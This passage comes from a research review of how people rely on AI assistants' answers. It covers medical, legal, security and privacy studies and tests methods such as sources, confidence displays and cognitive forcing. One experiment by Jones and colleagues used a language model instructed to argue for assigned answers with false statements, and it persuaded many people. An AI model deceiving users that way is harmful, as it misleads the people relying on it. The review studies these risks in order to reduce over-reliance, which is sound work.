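Some of the improvement may have come from physicians reconsidering their answers, since no group did so without CORA. The questions were also exam-style, and Chanda and colleagues used only those for which CORA had rated its retrieved material as sufficient. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model that a clinic could run on its own computers. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but we can't tell from these results whether physicians would catch those that remained.

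Doctors who have been taught about AI still seem to accept some of its wrong answers. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six invented cases, for which they could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive suggestions containing serious planted errors. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the ones who received error-free suggestions. According to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also compares two groups rather than each physician's answers before and after advice.

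### When a citation seems to support the answer

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the physicians' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought at least one of the passages supported CORA's answer.

| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

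When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they were much more willing to accept a correction and much less likely to resist a wrong answer. In 15 of 23 cases where a physician thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, the physician gave up the right one.

The physicians had good reason to take the passages seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. A developer who checks a cited GDPR article may likewise accept a wrong answer because the article covers the right topic.

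In the 75 disputes where CORA's answer had no apparent support, the physicians rejected 23 of its 25 wrong answers, which gives the RSR of 92%, but they also rejected 33 of its 50 right ones. They would have got ten more questions right by accepting all 75 answers.

It's less certain that the passages caused the difference. The physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages generously. The RSR figures also come from only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower one is 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both limits and propose experiments that vary the quality of the citations separately from the correctness of the answer.

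### Questioning the model and looking things up

Unlike the physicians, who could read CORA's passages but not ask it anything, the 192 participants in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) could question the model. Each person had four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct before and after talking to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had guessed correctly on exactly three of each person's four.

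Alone, these people were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. On average, they put the probability that the model's guess was right at about 53% before the conversation and about 81% afterwards. Their accuracy rose to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's guess.

The participants could tell right guesses from wrong ones to some extent. On average, the odds they gave to the model's guess rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would therefore move to about 82% for a right guess and 69% for a wrong one. When the model's guess was wrong, a typical conversation still left participants favouring the wrong answer.

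#### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This reduced how far they moved towards its guess. They were also more accurate than the other half when the guess was wrong, though the researchers had not planned the analysis that showed this. Overall, 73% of their final answers were right, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments, but the arguments did not significantly improve how much people gained from the conversation.

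Reading arguments for both sides did not make people's stated probabilities more accurate either. Their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's, probably because the other group had more confidence in a model that was usually right. If the model had been wrong half the time, the result might have been reversed.

#### How some people found the error

People still reached the right answer in 72 (37.5%) of the 192 conversations where the model's original guess was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it without openly contradicting itself later, so the person only needed to agree. Twelve more involved apparent misclicks, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information from the model.

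In the remaining 40, the participants had questioned the model successfully, either getting it to contradict itself or piecing together the right answer from its replies to different questions. The instructions had suggested ways to do this, such as asking for specific facts before a verdict, and presenting each possible answer as a true-or-false question in a new conversation. A developer could ask in one conversation whether a GPL library prevents them from releasing their program under the MPL, and in another whether it allows them to. If the assistant answers "yes" both times, at least one reply is wrong.

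This method works only if the mistake makes the model's answers inconsistent, and a model relying on an outdated rule may still answer consistently. Recchia and colleagues expect the method to become less useful as models become more consistent. GPT-3.5 is old, and current models probably contradict themselves less often.

#### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then gave 106 freelancers more time and access to the web. Each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes doing research without using other AI systems. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

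The list didn't help, as people with it got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%. Specialists who reviewed the suggested research questions thought only about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After doing their research, participants had more confidence in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the experiment that paid $15 for nearly every right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Such evidence is easy to find for a long answer, because most of its statements may be true even if its conclusion is false. If an assistant makes nine correct statements about the GDPR and one wrong one about the developer's contract, a developer who checks five of the ten at random has an even chance of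 missing the wrong one and confirming all five.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, doing as well as the people who had GPT-4's help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the results suggest that some people would do better to research a question before asking a model.

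### An assistant that keeps being wrong

Developers rarely find out whether an answer about law was correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much such feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again.

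In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, using false statements if necessary. It defended the right answer in all of the first four conversations for some participants, and the wrong answer in all four for others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the participant's unaided answer.

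| Share who ended with the model's answer on the fifth question | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce people's reliance on the model (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). With feedback, people learned to follow the bad adviser less, but those who were unsure of their own answer still followed it 61% of the time. After the fifth question, participants given this adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average, but that rating doesn't show how much they distrusted it when deciding whether to follow it.

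In the two bottom rows, everyone started with the right answer, at an average confidence of 95%, and the model was always wrong, so the share who resisted is an RSR. After four wrong answers from the model, that share was 79% with feedback and 52% without.

Feedback could also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Among people who had just seen the model proved right four times, two-thirds gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of. Developers who have seen an assistant do well on code might likewise accept its first legal answer when it is wrong. The experiment didn't test whether trust spreads from one field to another, because all five questions came from the same mixed set.

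People without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But the errors they noticed didn't make them trust the model less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

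People were somewhat harder to talk out of a right answer when they were more confident in it. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a model would talk 82% of people out of a right answer they held with 50% confidence, and 60% out of one they held with 90% confidence. But confidence was a poor sign of being right, because 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject knew more about it but were no better at resisting the model.

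#### Models and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, participants sought advice by text from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all advice seekers received feedback. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%, including conversations where they had agreed with the adviser from the start. When they disagreed at first in their first conversation, they came to agree with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 50% of the time, so people relied heavily on the model before they had any evidence of its quality.

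A record of correct answers made GPT-5 more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers were also much less persuasive when they defended a wrong answer (33%) than a right one (65%). The gap for GPT-5 was smaller (63% and 78%) and not quite statistically significant.

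These human advisers had no special knowledge, so asking them was more like asking a colleague than a lawyer. They defended whichever answer the researchers assigned to them, and their messages were typically a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

The high rates of persuasion may not carry over to ordinary use, because participants earned nothing for being right and the models' task was to persuade them. An assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake might express doubt, or withdraw it when challenged.

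### Help and error in security decisions

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, studied questions closer to a developer's work. They gave six tasks to 21 master's students with a background in security. Eleven students worked unaided, and the other ten could use any language model. The study did not record unaided answers from those ten.

The model helped most with routine questions. When students had to decide whether emails were phishing attempts, only 18% of the unaided group recognised the one genuine email, compared with 88% of the group with a model. That group had ten people, who can't produce a figure of 88% if all of them answer, so some presumably skipped the question. Students with a model also came closer to the researchers' ranking of six passwords, though part of that ranking is debatable because it places one random 12-character password above another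 whose characters look less thoroughly mixed.

On the harder tasks, help from a model sometimes led students to wrong answers. The students had to match defences to threats. One defence was redundancy, meaning spare systems or copies that keep a service running if an attack disables part of it. Redundancy is useful against attacks that flood a service with traffic or lock its files, but students with a model often chose it against long-running covert intrusions and attacks on previously unknown flaws, where it offers little protection. In another question, the right answer was to share information about threats with other organisations, but several of these students chose automated responses or decoy systems instead.

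All of these are real defences, so a wrong match can sound professional. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that the models' fluency hid a lack of understanding and led students to accept confident but incorrect replies. That is plausible, but the results don't show what these students would have chosen alone, so it is unclear whether the model misled students who would have chosen correctly or just failed to help those who would have been wrong anyway.

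Students also rated security policies and possible responses to an attack. Those with an LLM gave more uniform ratings, which Pekaric and colleagues take as a possible sign of clearer understanding. But the students may have been repeating similar advice from similar models, in which case the uniformity would not show that their ratings were accurate.

The paper's main psychological finding is also uncertain. Students with a model did better if they scored higher on a questionnaire about recovering from stress (a correlation of 0.86), but only ten students had a model, and their questionnaire scores hardly varied (a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30). *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a larger study with 58 participants, found that working with a model reduced errors in detecting phishing and network intrusions. Both results are compatible with models helping people on recognisable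 problems and misleading them on less familiar ones.

### Whether this applies to developers

The physicians were judging questions in their own field. They could compare CORA's answer with their training and with patients they had treated, and on their own they answered 70.8% of questions correctly. A developer who asks about data transfers may not know enough to give a reliable answer alone. Recchia and colleagues' participants, who chose correctly between two options 55% of the time, are probably a better comparison for that developer.

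Without that knowledge, readers can infer very little about judgement from a rise in accuracy. Suppose a developer guesses on 100 yes/no questions about privacy law and gets 50 right. The assistant gets 80 right, including 40 of the 50 the developer got right and 40 of the 50 the developer got wrong. The developer then adopts 60% of the answers that contradict their own, choosing them at random. This corrects 24 mistakes and introduces 6, so accuracy rises from 50% to 68%, compared with 80% if the developer had accepted every answer. Helpful changes outnumber harmful ones by four to one, almost as in the physician study, although the developer used no judgement in choosing which answers to adopt.

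The RAIR in this example is 0.6 and the RSR is 0.4. They add up to 1, as they do on average whenever a person accepts right and wrong corrections at the same rate. The physicians' figures add up to 1.29, so the physicians had some ability to tell right corrections from wrong ones. For developers asking about law, this sum would be more informative than the gain in accuracy.

Experts and novices may also make different kinds of mistake. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to reject good advice and novices to accept bad advice. The physicians fit the pattern for experts, since they rejected 61 right answers and replaced 17 of their own right answers with wrong ones. Developers judging a security warning about their own code might fit it too. On legal questions, the same developers are novices, so over-reliance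 is the greater concern.

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) found that people without legal training favoured a model's advice over a lawyer's, even though they could tell the two apart. Robbie (2025) reports that the research tested 288 people's willingness to act on the advice in three experiments. Preferring the model is not necessarily a mistake, because its advice may sometimes be better. However, people who can tell whether a lawyer wrote the advice can't necessarily tell whether it is legally correct.

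Results also depend on which questions researchers choose. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) mainly tests the effects of explanations and sources. Participants shown neither agreed with 78% of the model's wrong answers but only 67% of its right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. With some combinations of licences, a developer's intuition and a model's mistake may similarly lead to the same wrong answer.

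Developers have one advantage over the people in these experiments, because they know things about their company that the assistant does not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They suspect that, on factual questions, participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. A developer could do something similar with the parts of a question. They may be unable to judge what EU law requires, but if they know the company hasn't signed standard contractual clauses, they can reject an answer that assumes it has.

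## Tests of ways to match reliance to correctness

A developer who rejects every answer from an assistant will never over-rely on it, but will also lose every right answer it gives. A good method of improving reliance should therefore make people accept fewer wrong answers without making them accept fewer right ones. The MD5 experiment tested warnings and guidelines, but it could measure only whether they reduced acceptance of wrong answers, because the assistant's advice on password storage was always bad.

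Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether three methods helped people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question without help, read advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. A second also saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice, a third saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain of, and a fourth received guidance that did not state the answer outright.

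The methods reduced over-reliance, but mostly because people followed the advice less often, including when it was right. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better when to follow the model, and only on the logic questions. The experiment had just two such questions, so this is weak evidence for adding a disclaimer to every answer. People may also stop reading a notice they see every day. Withholding the direct answer helped people keep their own correct answers on both tasks, but they took significantly longer.

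### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tests two features that most assistants already have, explanations and links to sources. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional assistant, Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. A reply could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants answered each question only once, after reading the reply, so the results show how often they agreed with Theta but not how often it changed their minds.

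| Theta's reply included | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers attribute this to deliberately choosing hard questions, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages.

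Explanations fail the standard because they raised agreement with wrong answers by almost 5 percentage points, as well as raising agreement with right ones by 11. Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. But people who saw sources without an explanation still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. When half its answers are wrong, people do slightly better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, and people still agreed with its right answers and its wrong answers as often as before, they would score about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. People would do equally well with either format if the assistant were right about 57% of the time. These estimates are rough, because people may treat a better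 assistant differently.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and worse ones might help less.

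#### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

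The researchers suggest that software could flag contradictions. Their data can't show whether this would meet the standard, because none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. People might also lose trust in a right answer if its explanation contained a slip. The contradictions came from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. These contradictions were also easy to see, whereas a developer may need legal knowledge to notice that two statements about a licence conflict.

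Asking the assistant to reconsider did not help much either. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people answered three questions with ChatGPT, then answered them again using follow-up requests, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

### Showing how confident the model is

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model's stated confidence does not match its accuracy. In the first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 70% in one group, 80% in another and 60% in the third.

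| Average stated confidence | Misuse of wrong advice | Disuse of right advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (well calibrated) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41.3% | – | 7.2 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | – | 83.3% | 6.5 points |

These rates are useful for comparing the groups with each other but not with groups in other studies. The well-calibrated group adopted the AI's advice 57% of the time, which would be impossible if it had rejected 73% of right suggestions and 72% of wrong ones on the same questions, so the denominators must differ.

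People lost a substantial part of the benefit when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated by ten points. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy and gave them feedback after each practice question. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. They accepted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions but also rejected more of its right ones, so their results did not improve significantly. They lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, when they could have just subtracted ten points from its stated confidence. Correcting the percentages would be better than warning people about them, but for legal questions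 this requires a large set of answers that experts have already marked.

#### Highlighting doubtful code

A single percentage doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. Models write text and code in small pieces called *tokens*, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. A tool can highlight the tokens that had a low probability.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlighting in AI-generated code with 30 programmers at a large American technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes per program to correct three short Python programs written by Codex, all containing errors. One program had no highlights, one had low-probability tokens highlighted, and one had highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to change.

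| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Highlighting tokens by probability had no measurable benefit over no highlighting. Programmers changed the highlighted tokens a little more often than the others, so O'Brien and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the highlights did not change programmers' behaviour. The highlighted tokens may have needed more changes anyway, though.

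A low token probability often means only that several options would have worked, such as different names for a variable. A model can also assign a high probability to a mistake. In a legal answer, it might split the probability between "may" and "can" but assign a high probability to the name of an outdated data transfer agreement.

The highlights of likely edits come closer to meeting the standard, since programmers changed most of the highlighted tokens and left more of the rest alone. They finished significantly faster than with the probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. To create these highlights, Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine programmers correct the code, six for each program. They then marked the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The highlights were therefore based on where people had found errors in these exact programs.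 A version for licence questions would need records of lawyers correcting similar answers.

Even these highlights missed an error in one program. The only highlight marked an unwanted zero. Deleting the zero was enough to pass every test the programmers could run, but the program still failed on one unusual input.

### Making people think first

Confidence signals help only if people pay attention to them. *Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a question before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

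The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made participants answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants made the same mistake 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. On a stricter measure that also counted the replacement, the rates were 30% and 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The forcing figures combine all three versions, which did not differ significantly from each other, so we can't conclude from them that answering first works better than waiting.

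The forcing designs did not make people more accurate overall. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% with the ordinary designs. On questions where the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of those questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three-quarters from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

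Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but not more mentally demanding. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when its suggestions were wrong. This is awkward for companies, because developers can switch to another assistant if they find one annoying. On the stricter measure of accuracy, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work.

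Answering first may also not help a developer much if they can only guess, though they might find a more specific question easier to answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

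Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Adding the "what if" questions did not reduce over-reliance further, although people who tried both kinds in a separate study found the "what if" questions more helpful. The researchers set out to measure over-reliance but not under-reliance, so the result does not show whether the questions also made people reject correct answers. The approach could suit specialist questions, because a developer who can't judge a conclusion about data transfers can still check an assumption behind it, such as whether the provider has joined the EU-US framework.

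### Adapting to the user's trust

The methods so far treat every user alike, but a warning that helps someone who trusts the assistant too much could make a sceptic reject more correct answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) first measured how much reliance varied with trust. When doctors reported high trust in a simulated assistant, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

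Srinivasan and Thomason's method adapts the assistant's help to these changes. A person answers each question, sees the assistant's advice, and answers again. They then learn the right answer and rate their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. If the rating is below 5, the assistant adds an argument for its next answer. If the rating is above 8, it gives a reason why its next answer might be wrong. Otherwise, it adds nothing.

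The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on two-option science questions. Thirty people received the adaptive help and another 30 did not.

| | No adaptation | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

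The first two rows count only questions on which the person initially disagreed with the model, so they show that the RAIR at low trust rose from about 0.35 to 0.56, and the RSR at high trust from about 0.44 to 0.58.

Each of these rates covers only one kind of mistake. An argument for the model's answer could make sceptics accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. To check for this, Srinivasan and Thomason added the over-reliance and under-reliance rates across all moments of low or high trust. The sum fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the drop in one rate outweighed any rise in the other. Of these experiments, this one had the best result against the standard, but it tested only 60 people on one kind of question.

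Timing seems to matter. In earlier experiments with simulated assistants, arguments for or against an answer generally helped less when people saw them every time. A forced ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when users' trust was high. Telling sceptical users for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" did not help, and it would have misled them in a real product because the AI did no extra thinking.

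This method would be hard to use for legal questions. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which developers rarely do in law, and reported their trust each time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of the interaction instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust. High trust is also sometimes justified. If an assistant is far more accurate than the developer, arguments against its answers may do more harm than good.

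### Asking the developer questions

Apart from the doctors and the programmers who corrected code, the participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public. Researchers have also tested warnings, guidelines and security instructions on programmers, but only for password storage. None of these experiments asked developers to judge an answer about privacy law or licensing.

*PrivacyAkinator* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a privacy tool on developers, who answer the model's questions rather than asking their own. A developer first describes a feature in a sentence or two, for example one that tracks whether people in a video call are paying attention. The tool turns this into an editable list of requirements. The developer then answers up to 25 multiple-choice questions on topics such as consent and how long the company will keep the data.

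The questions come from a catalogue of design decisions that the researchers compiled from the privacy literature and 10,000 news articles. The tool prioritises decisions that often appear alongside those the developer has already made. At the end, it fills in part of a NIST privacy risk worksheet and suggests possible problems, which the developer can accept, reject or add to. The developer still has to judge how likely and how serious each risk is.

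Li and colleagues compared the tool with the ordinary worksheet. The 24 participants, most of them beginners in privacy, each used both, but on different tasks.

| | Worksheet alone | PrivacyAkinator |
|---|---|---|
| Key privacy decisions covered | 42.6% | 89.3% |
| Total decisions recorded | 12.9 | 28.9 |
| Time | 35.8 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

Participants covered more than twice as many key decisions. The paper describes this as 47% more, but 47 is the difference in percentage points.

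The tool's questions name the decisions the researchers were looking for, and the scores include text the tool wrote. Coverage therefore shows how complete the worksheet was, not how much the developer understood. It also doesn't show whether the decisions were right. A developer who chooses to keep location data for ten years has covered storage time, even if the choice is unlawful. The list of key decisions came from students and researchers with privacy training, not lawyers.

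The evaluation also doesn't show how many of the tool's suggested problems were wrong or how often participants accepted them, so the tool can't be judged by the same standard as the other methods. One participant said that answering the tool's questions made you "kind of shut off the thinking part of your brain" and not look any further. If the tool never asks about an important risk, a developer may assume there is none.

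Still, developers are better able to answer these questions than to judge a legal opinion, because they know, or can find out, where the app stores its data and who can see it. In the fitness app sessions, most participants discussed the reuse of data for ads but left it off their lists. A direct question might have prompted more of them to write it down.

### Referring the question to an expert

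A developer who sends a question to a lawyer no longer has to decide whether the assistant is right. If the lawyer is reliable, the company rejects wrong answers and keeps right ones, which meets the standard but takes the lawyer's time. But many developers have no expert to ask. Li and colleagues designed PrivacyAkinator partly for start-ups and small organisations, which often lack privacy specialists. Even developers who have an expert may not ask, as in the health app study.

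Whether to refer a question depends on the likely loss as well as the fee. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong, *s* the chance that the expert would catch the error, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of the consultation, including any delay. Referral is worthwhile when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

If a consultation costs €450 and the expert would catch nine errors in ten, referring an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong saves money on average when a mistake would cost more than €5,000. If the chance of error is 1%, the threshold rises to €50,000. A developer can rarely estimate the chance of error, *p*, for a legal answer, but may have a rough idea of the cost of a mistake, *L*.

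A company can also use the assistant's record on each type of question to decide which answers a lawyer should review. The invented assistant correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about single licences and 40 of 100 about combinations of licences. If the company can pay a lawyer to review half of the 200 answers and picks them at random, the lawyer will see about 35 of the 70 wrong ones. If it picks all the answers about combinations instead, the lawyer will see 60. The developer doesn't have to judge any individual answer, but someone with legal knowledge must first have measured the assistant's accuracy on both types of question.

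Letting developers decide when to contact the lawyer by how unsure they feel is riskier. Jones and colleagues found that people are often wrong when they feel sure, so developers might never ask the lawyer about the questions they most need help with.

Experts can over-rely on assistants too, as some of the physicians who used CORA did. If a developer forwards the assistant's reply to a lawyer and asks "Is this correct?", the lawyer may over-rely on it in the same way. It would be safer to send the lawyer only the facts and the question, and show them the assistant's answer after they have given their own.
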